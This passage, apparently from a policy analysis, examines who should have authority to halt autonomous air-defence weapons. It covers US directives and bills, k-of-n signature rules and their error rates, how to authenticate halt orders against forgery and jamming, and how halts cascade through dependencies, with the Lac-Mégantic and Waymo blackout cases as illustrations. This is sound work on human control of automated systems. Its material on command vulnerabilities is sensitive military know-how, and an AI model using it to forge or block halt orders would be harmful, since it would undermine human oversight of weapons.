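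The directive's future is uncertain. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wrote in an AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The memo's public text doesn't support this, because it never mentions the directive or that requirement. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023.

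The memo could still weaken the directive. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, including the directive's, which are departmental policy. A waiver might let a weapon reach units before anyone has tested its halt controls. The memo also sets a target of putting the newest commercial AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. The target isn't specific to launcher software, but fast updates make it more likely that many units will acquire the same new fault at once, so someone needs the authority to stop an update before it spreads.

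Agent Network, one of the memo's projects, aims to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. If an agent assigned targets to launchers in all three sectors of the fictional theatre, no single sector commander would control it. A sector commander could tell local crews to ignore the agent's assignments, but only someone with authority over all three sectors could halt the agent.

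The White House memorandum required the update by 3 September 2026. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking what would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan proposed clearer definitions for it, and no new version appears to have been published since. The 2023 text therefore remains the best available guide to American policy.

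Under the White House memorandum, no company may be able to disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a country's defences during a commercial or political dispute. But a company engineer who discovers a dangerous fault must find an official who can approve a halt before stopping the software. A halt rule should name that official and give the company a phone number that someone answers at all hours.

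The HALO Act, the U.S. Senate bill discussed earlier, would make a *designated commander* accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and give that person "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon.

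Read literally, this definition refers to the theatre commander, or perhaps someone above. Each battery in the fictional theatre has its own commander, but the theatre commander or that superior is the highest-ranking officer with authority over all of them. The sponsors may have meant the senior officer directly responsible for a particular weapon, in which case the word "highest" is misleading. Under the literal reading, even a minor dispute about one launcher could go to a four-star officer if control over the use of force includes control over stopping it.

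However, the bill requires that operators be able to disable a weapon, so someone at the console could still stop it. The bill is also stricter than the directive about a weapon that can't stay within its limits, because more operator input alone would not allow it to continue.

These clauses cover the bottom of the chain of command and, read literally, the top. They apply to each weapon system and do not distinguish a halt of one launcher from a halt of every launcher in a theatre. The bill would require the defense secretary to issue rules, within 90 days of enactment, for a clear chain of command over these weapons, modelled on the chain for other operations. Those rules could make the distinction by specifying who may order each scope of halt.

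### Who sees the fault and who sees the battle

Time is the best argument for local authority. Suppose a launcher fires at a friendly aircraft 20 kilometres away, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, so it will arrive in about 20 seconds. If the operator recognises the mistake after 8 seconds, 12 remain. Pressing a hold fire control might take 2 seconds. Calling the sector headquarters might take 25, with 10 to explain the problem, 10 for a decision and 5 to relay the order, which would be too late to save the aircraft. These figures are illustrative, but doubling the distance would add only 20 seconds, barely enough for the call. Even the battery commander may be too far from the console, so the operator needs authority to halt the engagement too.

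Local holders of halt authority also see things that never appear in a report. A crew may notice that the launcher turns toward the wrong part of the sky, or that the software's confidence score jumps for no apparent reason. If they have to persuade a distant officer before halting the system, they may wait for better evidence and halt it too late.

But local people are the first to see only some faults. Suppose each of the twelve batteries normally misidentifies one aircraft a month, and after a software update each misidentifies one a day. A crew that sees a single error on the first day has little reason to suspect anything new. A theatre headquarters that receives all the reports sees twelve errors in a day instead of the usual twelve in a month, so it can easily spot the pattern, provided that crews report errors they have already corrected. Halt authority over a software version should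 therefore sit with someone who receives reports from all the batteries that run it.

Local commanders also know less about what a halt would put at risk. A battery commander may want to take a launcher out of automatic fire because of one strange track. The sector commander may know that a neighbouring battery is reloading and that thirty drones are ten minutes away. Stopping the launcher might still be right, but the battery commander can't judge that without knowing about the reload and the drones. An enemy could exploit this by making hostile drones look friendly to one battery just before an attack, hoping its commander will stop firing.

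This favours requiring higher authority for halts that last, without changing who may order emergency halts. An operator who calls hold fire on one target gives up one engagement, whereas a commander who takes a battery out of automatic fire changes the defence for as long as the restriction lasts. The battery commander could reasonably be allowed to do this immediately, with the sector commander reviewing it within minutes. During an attack, the area air defence commander might require prior consent for any halt of a whole battery, but that condition should never extend to hold fire at a single target.

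Higher officers may distrust a warning from a junior crew, or hesitate to switch off a system they championed. They also depend on communications that an enemy will try to cut. Each officer with halt authority therefore needs a named deputy who works from a different place. If a sector headquarters stops answering, battery commanders should keep the authority to halt their own batteries, and authority over the sector should pass to the deputy. If no deputy has been named, two officers might both believe they hold that authority, or neither might.

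### A draft allocation for the fictional theatre

The allocation below follows from these arguments and does not copy any military's rule. It sets who may order each halt, but not how many other people must approve the wider halts.

| What the order would halt | Who may raise the alarm | Who may order it | Who must hear of it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement | Anyone, including the pilot of a threatened aircraft | Any operator at the weapon's controls, or the battery commander | The battery commander |
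| One launcher's automatic fire | Any crew member or technician | The operator or battery commander | The sector commander |
| One battery | Any crew member, technician or neighbouring commander | The battery commander, until two batteries in the sector are out; then only with the sector commander's consent | The sector commander and the army brigade |
| One sector's fusion node | The node's crew, or any crew that receives its tracks | The sector commander | All units that use its tracks, and the area air defence commander |
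| All automatic fire in one sector | Any battery commander or the node's crew | The sector commander, with other signatories | The area air defence commander and neighbouring sectors |
| A software update that has not yet reached the batteries | Any user, tester or supplier | The engineer responsible for the software | The area air defence commander |
| A software version already in use across the theatre | Any battery commander, engineer or supplier | The area air defence commander, with other signatories who include the responsible engineer | The theatre commander and every sector |
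| The theatre's whole automated force | Any sector commander or the responsible engineer | The theatre commander, with other signatories | The national leadership |
| The whole force, in every theatre | Any theatre commander or the responsible engineer | The defence minister, with other signatories | Every theatre commander |

The engineer may stop an unreleased update without anyone else's approval because the batteries keep running the version they already have. If the update repairs a known danger, however, the engineer should consult the area air defence commander before delaying it. Halting a version already in use would take weapons away from the defence, so that decision requires both the engineer's knowledge and a commander's.

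The fusion node is the hardest case. Its crew may be the first to see false tracks, but halting the node would also stop the drones and batteries that rely on it. If the crew had to wait for the sector commander, those weapons might fire at friendly aircraft or at aircraft that aren't there. The crew could instead be allowed to mark particular tracks as unreliable, which would block automatic fire at those tracks and leave the rest of the picture in use. Marking most of the tracks would amount to halting the node, so the same limit should apply as with the batteries, and the sector commander would have to decide beyond some number of tracks.

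## Setting the number of signatures and the time allowed

The draft allocation lets a battery commander act alone to stop one launcher, but it requires "other signatories" to stop automatic fire across a sector or a theatre, without specifying how many. Each extra signature guards against a wrongful halt but makes it more likely that a necessary halt will be missed, because a signatory may be asleep, out of radio contact or dead.

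### Both error rates from one formula

Under a *k of n* rule, n people may approve a halt, and approval from any k of them is enough. Suppose the area air defence commander suspects a fault in the launchers' software and asks five signatories to approve a halt across the theatre. If the fault is real, each signatory has a probability a of replying in time and agreeing. If it isn't, each has a probability w of approving the halt anyway. As long as the signatories act independently, the chance that exactly i of them approve a necessary halt follows the binomial formula:

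C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For example, C(5, 2) is 10 because two approvals out of five can come from ten different pairs. Adding up the formula for every i from k to n gives the halt's *availability*, the chance that it goes through when a halt is needed. One minus the availability is the chance of a missed halt. Replacing a with w in the same sum gives the chance of a wrongful halt.

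As an invented example, suppose each of the five people independently approves a necessary halt with probability a = 0.8 and a mistaken one with probability w = 0.02. If one signature is enough, a necessary halt fails only when all five people fail to approve it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. But any one of them can also halt the forces in the theatre by mistake, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent.

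| Signatures required, out of five | Necessary halts that go through | Unfounded requests that end in a wrongful halt | Average wait for the last signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 9.6% | 0.8 minutes |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.38% | 1.8 minutes |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.008% | 3.1 minutes |
| 4 | 73.7% | Under 0.0001% | 5.1 minutes |
| 5 | 32.8% | Under 0.0001% | 9.1 minutes |

A second signature is worth requiring because it makes wrongful halts 25 times rarer, while the share of necessary halts that fail rises only to about 1 in 150. A third signature makes wrongful halts rarer still, but raises that share to about 1 in 17. Requiring all five would block two out of three necessary halts, so unanimity is a poor rule even when halting is very dangerous.

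Adding people to the list can reduce both errors at once. With seven signatories and three approvals required, availability is 99.5 per cent and the wrongful rate is 0.03 per cent, both better than with two approvals out of five. However, it means training, equipping and interrupting two more people.

### What a minute of waiting costs

The waits in the table assume that replies take four minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which most replies are quick and a few are very slow. With five people replying, the first reply arrives after an average of 4/5 of a minute. Four people are then left, so the second takes another 4/4 of a minute on average. The third, fourth and fifth add 4/3, 4/2 and 4/1 minutes.

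Under the same distribution, availability also depends on the deadline. A signatory who takes four minutes to reply on average has an 80 per cent chance of replying within about 6.4 minutes, so the availability figures in the table apply to a deadline of that length. If the order has to go out within three minutes, availability drops to 85 per cent with two signatures and 55 per cent with three. A ten-minute deadline raises these figures to 99.98 and 99.5 per cent. A rule that sets only the number of signatures therefore leaves the risk of a missed halt largely undetermined.

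The faster a fault does harm, the shorter the deadline should be. In the earlier example of a bad software update, each of twelve batteries misidentified one aircraft a day, or one every two hours across the theatre. During a 3.1-minute wait for three signatures, about 0.03 misidentifications would occur on average, and a crew might still prevent harm from those with a hold fire. But if the launchers fired at every friendly aircraft, and one came into range every two minutes, the same wait would put one or two aircraft in danger.

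Faster operations may make the second case more common. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in that war, as saying that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper was describing how fast the tools sift data, not how fast a fault does damage, but a force that finds targets faster can probably also hit the wrong ones faster.

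A rough calculation shows when each extra signature is worth requiring. It assumes that a suspected fault is as likely to be real as not, and that every signatory eventually replies. Raising the requirement from one signature to two prevents about nine wrongful halts in every hundred unfounded requests and delays each necessary halt by a minute. The second signature is therefore worth requiring if one wrongful halt does more harm than 11 minutes of the fault. The threshold rises to about six hours for a third signature and 18 days for a fourth.

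### When another signature is worth it

Sometimes a halt is useful only if it happens before a deadline. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved this version of the problem for machines built from unreliable parts and noted that the same analysis helps with committees.

The reasoning is short. Raising the requirement from k signatures to k + 1 changes the outcome only when exactly k people approve. If the halt was necessary, the extra requirement blocks it and does harm. If it was wrongful, the extra requirement prevents it. Weighing these two cases by their probabilities and costs gives a condition for adding the signature:

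β > (a/w)ᵏ × ((1 − a)/(1 − w))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

β is the odds that the halt is unnecessary, multiplied by the cost of a wrongful halt and divided by the cost of a missed one. The number of ways to choose k people appears on both sides and cancels out.

In the five-person example, a second signature is worth requiring when β is above 0.07, a third when it is above 13.6, and a fourth when it is above about 2,670. If half of all requests are unfounded and both errors do equal harm, β is 1 and the best rule is two signatures. If a wrongful halt instead does twenty times as much harm as a missed one, the best rule is three.

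The gaps between these thresholds matter more than their exact values. Each further signature needs a β 196 times larger, so a planner who misjudges the costs by a factor of five will usually still choose the right number of signatures, or miss it by one. The choice between two and three signatures is therefore not very sensitive to the cost of an unnecessary stand-down, which nobody can estimate precisely.

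### Asking in turn or all at once

A military would naturally send a halt request up the chain of command, with each officer approving it before passing it on. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) compares this arrangement with two others. The economics paper is about how organisations choose investment projects, but a proposed halt has the same structure, since it may be good or bad and the people judging it make mistakes.

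In a *hierarchy*, a proposal moves up one level at a time and passes only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, a proposal goes from one person to the next and passes as soon as one of them approves it. In a *committee*, everyone judges the proposal at the same time and it passes with k approvals. For the same number of people, a polyarchy accepts the most proposals, good and bad, and a hierarchy accepts the fewest.

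The hierarchy's worst feature for halts is delay. If five officers must reply in turn and each takes four minutes on average, the order takes an average of 20 minutes. Asking all five at once cuts the average to 9.1 minutes if all must approve, and to 1.8 minutes if two approvals are enough. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same ranking in general terms, with the committee fastest and the hierarchy slowest.

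The hierarchy does save effort. With the example's error rates, an unfounded request occupies just over one officer on average, because the first almost always rejects it, while a committee interrupts all five. A headquarters that receives many false alarms might therefore want a duty officer to screen requests, but if that officer wrongly stops one necessary request in five, availability falls below 80 per cent regardless of how the committee votes. It would be safer to send every request to the whole committee while the duty officer adds a comment.

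Sah and Stiglitz also found that a committee should require more approvals when more of the proposals it receives are bad. Suppose that 95 per cent of halt requests are unfounded and that both errors do equal harm. Then β is 19, and three signatures are best. If better evidence reduces the share of unfounded requests to half, two are enough. A military can therefore partly replace a signature with better evidence, for instance by attaching the radar recordings that prompted the request.

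Majority rule is sure to be best when members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one, and accepting proposals without scrutiny would break even on average. Signatories for a halt are unlikely to meet the first condition. In the example, each signatory fails to approve a necessary halt one time in five but approves a wrongful one only one time in fifty, so requiring two signatures out of five can work better than requiring three.

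In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) went further in favour of letting individuals act. They judged that the conditions under which polyarchies do better were the more plausible ones. That fits the lowest tier, where anyone at the controls can call hold fire. It is a weak argument for letting one person halt all the forces in a theatre, because a company can recover from a bad project much more easily than a city can recover from a missile attack.

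The committee model has its own weakness, because it treats each member's error rate as fixed. Sah and Stiglitz defend this by showing that, under certain conditions, members have no strategic reason to vote against their own evidence, however many approvals are required. The five signatories in the example meet those conditions, but officers can still become careless when they expect colleagues to check. If a three-signature rule makes each signatory approve a wrongful halt 10 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, the extra signature makes the defence less safe. Wrongful halts rise to 0.86 per cent, more than double the rate under a two-signature rule with careful signatories.

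### When every signatory sees the same false picture

All these figures assume that signatories make mistakes independently, and in a modern headquarters they often won't. Testifying before the U.S. House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) described the Pentagon's Maven Smart System as a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers from the White House down to forward-deployed forces. A shared picture helps people coordinate, but it also allows a single false track, planted by an enemy or produced by a software fault, to mislead every signatory at once.

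Suppose that in 1 per cent of the cases where no halt is necessary, false evidence convinces all five. The rate of wrongful halts is then 1.38 per cent with two signatures, 1.01 per cent with three and 1.00 per cent with five. Requiring more signatures can't reduce it below 1 per cent, because in those cases everyone who might have objected has seen the same false evidence.

Old data can have this effect without enemy involvement. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that problems with AI targeting come partly from military workflows that rely on incomplete, outdated or badly maintained data. If the theatre's list of friendly flight plans is a day old, three officers who consult it will make the same mistake.

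The remedy is to require approvals that rest on different information. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply this idea to targets. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For a halt, one approval might come from a commander who watches the fused radar picture and another from an engineer who reads the software's logs.

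The rule has to require one signature from a commander and one from an engineer, because listing both groups doesn't by itself prevent a halt based on false information. Suppose the list has three commanders and three engineers, and the false information fools only the commanders. If any two signatures are enough, two of the commanders can still order the halt.

| Rule for three commanders and three engineers | Necessary halts that go through | Wrongful halts with independent errors | Wrongful halts if a false picture fools all the commanders 1% of the time |
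|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the six | 99.8% | 0.57% | 1.56% |
| One commander and one engineer | 98.4% | 0.35% | 0.40% |

This also shows a flaw in the draft allocation, which requires both the area air defence commander and the responsible engineer to approve halting a software version already in use. If each post has one holder who replies in time 80 per cent of the time, both will do so only 64 per cent of the time. Adding signatories from other posts wouldn't help, because both of these posts must still approve. The deputy already proposed for each post should therefore have full power to sign, which raises the figure to 92 per cent. A second deputy for each post raises it to 98.4 per cent, the figure in the table.

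Jamming also sets a minimum rate of missed halts. If an enemy cuts off the whole panel 5 per cent of the time, at least 5 per cent of necessary halts will fail, even when one signature is enough. Spreading the signatories over different places and networks helps, but the rule should not require an approval from each network. Suppose the commanders use one link and the engineers another, and each link fails independently 5 per cent of the time. A rule that needs one signature from each group then misses 11 per cent of necessary halts. If everyone can use either link, it misses under 2 per cent. Signatories should have to draw on different information, but they should be able to send their approvals over any working link.

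The signatories' location also matters. If five of them work in one building, a single missile could kill them all. They may also talk to one another, which lets them pool what they know but can lead them all to adopt the first confident opinion. A sensible procedure would have each signatory look at the evidence and record a provisional answer before hearing the others.

### Whether wider halts need more signatures

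Stopping a theatre should take more signatures than stopping a sector only if the harm from a wrongful halt grows faster with scope than the harm from a missed one. Both harms are greater for a theatre. If tripling the number of launchers triples both, β stays the same and so does the best number of signatures.

In air defence, a halt that covers more launchers should often require more signatures. Harm from a software fault grows roughly with the number of launchers that have it, but the harm from stopping them can jump, because neighbouring batteries may cover for one that is missing but not if all twelve are stopped. This argument is strongest during an attack. On a quiet day, a wrongful stand-down may do very little harm while a faulty launcher can still shoot down an airliner, so a single signature could be right even for the whole theatre. A rule could set one number for peacetime and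 another for wartime, as long as a declared alert state determines which applies, so that officers don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

The risk of malice is a better reason to require a third signature than the risk of honest error. Suppose that one of five signatories works for the enemy, or that the enemy has stolen one signatory's credentials. Under a two-signature rule, the enemy needs one mistaken approval from the other four signatories, which has a 7.8 per cent chance per attempt. Under a three-signature rule, the enemy needs two, and the chance falls to 0.23 per cent. The enemy may try more than once, so repeated failed requests from one signatory should prompt an investigation.

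But war can kill signatories or cut them off permanently. If two of the five are lost, a three-signature halt needs all three who remain, and its availability falls from 94 to 51 per cent. The availability of a two-signature halt falls from 99 to 90 per cent, and a four-signature halt becomes impossible. These losses are likely to come together, and at the worst moment, because an enemy who wants to paralyse a defence will attack its headquarters first.

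Sah and Stiglitz show that a smaller committee should need fewer approvals, though the reduction should be smaller than the drop in membership. If a wrongful halt does twenty times as much harm as a missed one, and a halt is as likely to be necessary as not, Sah's formula gives three signatures out of five and two out of three. However, if the requirement fell automatically, an enemy could lower it by jamming two signatories and then deceive the rest. It is safer to replace missing signatories with named deputies who already hold credentials. The requirement should fall only after a responsible officer has confirmed that the missing signatories and their deputies can't return.

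Civilian experience suggests that missed halts deserve at least as much attention as wrongful ones, though it can't settle how many signatures to require. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where the harm was physical or the system was an AI agent, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop, which requiring fewer signatures would not have provided. A collection of harmful incidents is also poor evidence about needless halts.

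For the fictional theatre, two signatures seem right for halting automatic fire in a sector, and two or three for a halt across the whole theatre. A planner who wants more protection should generally lengthen the list of people who may sign, or require different sources of information, before adding a fourth signature. These conclusions rest on a simple model with invented numbers, so a military should replace those numbers with reply times and error rates from its own exercises.

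### Proving that an order is genuine

An order to stop firing during an attack could well be a trick. The battery that receives it needs to check that it comes from people entitled to give it, that enough of them approved it, and that nobody has altered or reused it.

Digital signatures can do most of this. Each signatory keeps a secret key inside a small hardware device, and every battery stores the matching public key. When a signatory approves the order, the device uses the secret key to compute a signature from the order's text. The battery's computer uses the public key to check that this device signed this text. The check fails if even one word has changed. The computer accepts the order once it has valid signatures from k different people on the same text.

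The text must specify which units must halt, the kind of halt, when the order was issued and when it expires. It also needs a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine order from an exercise and retransmit it during a raid. If one signatory approves weapons hold for a sector and another approves it for the whole theatre, each order has one approval, and the computer must not add them together. The signatures should stay attached to the order until it reaches the weapon. A halt may pass through several command systems built by different companies, and a fault or an intruder in one of them could otherwise turn a sector halt into a theatre halt.

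Cryptographers can also split one key into n shares so that any k holders can jointly produce a single signature. This *threshold signature* shortens the message, which helps on a weak radio link. But it doesn't show who took part, so headquarters would need a separate record to hold the signers to account.

If the data link fails, crews may have to use voice radio. Recognising a colleague's voice proves little now that software can imitate it. The traditional way to confirm who is speaking is challenge and reply, in which one operator reads out characters from a secret table and the other answers with the matching characters. This is slower than a digital check. An enemy could also use a captured table, so units replace the tables often. Headquarters has to cancel a signatory's key as soon as an enemy might have the device that holds it.

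A crew's response to an order it can't verify should depend on the order's scope. If the order is to hold fire on one target, the crew should obey first and check afterwards, as it would with a radioed warning. If the order is to halt across a theatre, the crew should keep operating and report the failed check, because an attacker would benefit from forging such an order. The battery commander could still halt the battery on local evidence in the meantime.

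None of these checks can show that a signatory understood the order. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a similar concern about targeting from witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. They said human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. The hearing appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held that afternoon, with witnesses including staff from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Their warning was about people who approve strikes, and they did not measure how often those approvals go wrong. But a signatory who has a few seconds to approve a halt is in much the same position, and may approve it simply because a colleague already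 has.

The deadline therefore has to include time to read the evidence. If reading adds two minutes to the usual reply time and the deadline stays at 6.4 minutes, availability falls from 99 to about 96 per cent with two signatures and from 94 to about 80 per cent with three. Extending the deadline to 8.4 minutes would restore the original figures, but a faulty force could then keep firing for up to two minutes longer.

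## Tracing what else stops when one unit is halted

Under the draft allocation, a sector commander can halt the sector's fusion node alone but needs other signatories to stop all automatic fire in the sector. This is backwards, because halting the node puts the drones and batteries out of action entirely, while stopping automatic fire still lets crews shoot by hand. To avoid such mistakes, planners have to work out a halt's effective scope before they decide who may order it.

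### How to trace a halt

The method takes five steps:

1. List every system in the force, including radars, radio links, generators, software services and headquarters.
2. For each system, write down what it needs to do its job and which inputs can replace one another.
3. Mark the units that the order names.
4. Mark every system that no longer has enough of something it needs.
5. Repeat step 4 until it adds no new marks. The marked systems are the halt's effective scope.

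Step 2 takes the most work. Inputs that can replace one another form a group, and a system keeps working as long as every group it needs has at least its minimum number of working members. If a node can build its picture from any two of four radars, the radars form a group with a minimum of two. Mains power and a generator form a group with a minimum of one. An input that nothing can replace is a group by itself.

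With some details added, the list for one sector of the fictional theatre might look like this:

| System | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Fusion node | Any two of the sector's four search radars; mains power or a generator |
| Interceptor drones | Tracks from the node; a radio link to their operators |
| Each missile battery | Tracks from the node; mains power or a generator |
| Short-range guns | Their own radar; mains power or a generator |

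Each battery also has a radar that guides its missiles, but that radar can't search the whole sky, so it can't replace the node.

If an officer halts the node, the first pass marks the drones and the four batteries. The second pass marks nothing more, because neither the guns nor the search radars depend on the node.

The effect of halting a search radar depends on how many are already out of action. The node has four and needs at least two, so it keeps running after the first and second halts. The third halt leaves it with one, so the node stops, and the drones and batteries stop with it, which shuts down most of the sector. A trace therefore has to start from everything already out of action, including what the enemy has destroyed and what crews have withdrawn for repair. In wartime that list changes by the hour, so a computer should repeat the trace after every change.

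People can work through the list in any order. Losing an input never brings another system back, so marks are only added, and two careful officers will mark the same systems. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of how failures spread, makes the same point about models with fixed dependencies, where the outcome depends only on how the network is connected. The order does matter in models where systems have limited capacity and can fail from overload.

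### Matching the tier to the effective scope

An order to halt a unit should therefore need the same approvals as an order that named everything it would stop. The earlier estimate was that halting automatic fire across the sector needs two signatures, so halting the node should need at least two. Otherwise, an officer who failed to get approval to halt four batteries could halt the node and get the same result.

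However, a hub may be the unit that most urgently needs stopping. If the node labels friendly aircraft as missiles, every battery in the sector may fire at them. The node's crew could shut it down in seconds, whereas collecting any two signatures from a list of five takes 1.8 minutes on average under the earlier assumptions. Each weapon that depends on the node increases the harm from both a wrongful halt and a missed one.

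The delay is smaller than it seems because the draft already makes the crew wait for the sector commander, who takes four minutes on average to reply. The quickest two of the five signatories would reply sooner. While the signatures come in, crews can call hold fire on individual targets, and the node's crew can mark particular tracks as unreliable.

A better answer is to make the node less critical. If a neighbouring sector's node can supply the same tracks, halting the faulty node stops only one computer, and one officer could safely order it. But a backup helps only if it doesn't share the fault. All three nodes in the theatre may run the same software, and if they do, the neighbouring node could produce the same false tracks. A simpler backup, such as unmerged reports straight from the radars, is less likely to fail in the same way.

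Switching to a backup also changes which units depend on which node. Once sector 1 draws its tracks from sector 2's node, halting that node would stop the drones and eight batteries in two sectors. The same halt order could affect one sector in the morning and two by the afternoon, and it should require more signatures when it affects more sectors.

The other answer is a halt in which the node keeps sending tracks but labels them all unfit for automatic fire. This does less harm than a full halt if the suspicion proves wrong. One officer could reasonably have the power to order it for a few minutes while others decide whether to shut the node down. It is riskier during a mass attack, because manual fire may be too slow to stop one.

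### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

A trace can also go wrong because a listed substitute doesn't work. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about 12 kilometres above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer tightened hand brakes on seven vehicles. The locomotives' air brakes also held the train, but they needed a running engine to keep up their pressure. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, but the engineer tested them with the air brakes still on, so the test couldn't show whether they could do so.

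Later that night the one locomotive left running caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the fire went out. Air then began to leak from the brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay where it was:

| Moment | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total |
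|---|---|---|---|
| With the locomotive running | 48,600 lb | 215,500 lb | 264,100 lb |
| About an hour after the shutdown | 48,600 lb | 97,400 lb | 146,000 lb |

Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town at 65 miles an hour, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The chain of dependencies was short. The air brakes needed pressure, the pressure needed a compressor, and the compressor needed a running locomotive. On paper there were several substitutes, but none of them worked:

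- The hand brakes supplied only a third of the necessary force.
- Two other locomotives could have restarted automatically when the pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down.
- Cutting the electrical power could have triggered an emergency device that applies the brakes, but the way the railway had wired it prevented this.
- A fast leak would have set off the brakes on every car, but this one was too slow.

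The railway's traffic controller knew that no locomotive was running. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the controller assumed that the hand brakes were sufficient and didn't connect the shutdown with the brakes. The shutdown was one of many causes; the board's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including a cheap engine repair and weak oversight.

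The accident suggests two additions to a military's list of inputs. Planners should count a substitute only after someone has tested it with the main input switched off. They should also record, beside each mark in the trace, how long the system can last after losing that input. The train stood still for an hour after the shutdown, and the firefighters had left before it moved. In the fictional theatre, a battery running on a generator might look unaffected by a power cut until the fuel ran out six hours later. If permission for automatic fire expires unless headquarters renews it, halting the computer that sends the renewals would also have a delayed effect.

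Perez recounts that Canada's regulator responded by forbidding railways to leave a stopped locomotive unattended on a main track while it is coupled to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Units can also depend on people, whose time is limited. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo operates about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

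This worked at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the first few hours brought no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

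Each of these stops was local and cautious, and one car waiting for a few seconds does little harm. But the stopped cars all needed the same remote staff. Waymo would not tell city officials how many cars there are for each remote employee, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front, so cars that would have paused briefly now block the street.

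SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area during those hours, so SFCTA's figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, and the blackout also disrupted mobile networks, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the queue alone.

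The stops also affected vehicles that had no connection with Waymo's staff. SFCTA reports that at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, published a comment noting that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. The U.S. Navy's test boats had posed a similar hazard when they idled. The list of what a system needs should therefore include physical space, such as a clear road or channel.

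Halts in air defence can create the same kind of queue. Suppose a software fault leads a sector commander to switch off automatic fire and require all four batteries to request approval before each shot. If every battery finds two targets a minute and the commander needs 15 seconds to judge each one, eight requests arrive every minute and the commander answers four. After five minutes, 20 targets are waiting, and the newest request will wait five minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 kilometres in that time. The batteries have power, tracks and missiles, so a trace that ignored the commander's workload would show them all as working.

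Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. Similarly, when the queue passes a set length, a sector could permit battery commanders to engage any target they have positively identified as hostile and ask only about the doubtful ones.

Failures like this may not appear until many units need help at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi fleets can cope with an earthquake. By the same reasoning, a military that has tested halting one battery has learned little about halting twelve at once.

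### Stopping more to lose less

Backup feeds can fail from overload too. Suppose each of the theatre's three fusion nodes normally handles 100 tracks and can handle at most 150. An officer halts the node in sector 1, and its 100 tracks pass automatically to sector 2. The sector 2 node now has 200 tracks and fails. Those 200 pass to sector 3, where the last node now has 300 and fails as well. Halting one node has stopped every drone and battery in the theatre, although the list showed a substitute for each node.

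Operators could prevent this by dividing sector 1's tracks equally between the other two nodes, which would bring each exactly to its limit. If only sector 2 can take over, its operators could drop the 50 least important tracks, such as aircraft flying away. They would have to drop them before the switch, because afterwards the node would already have failed.

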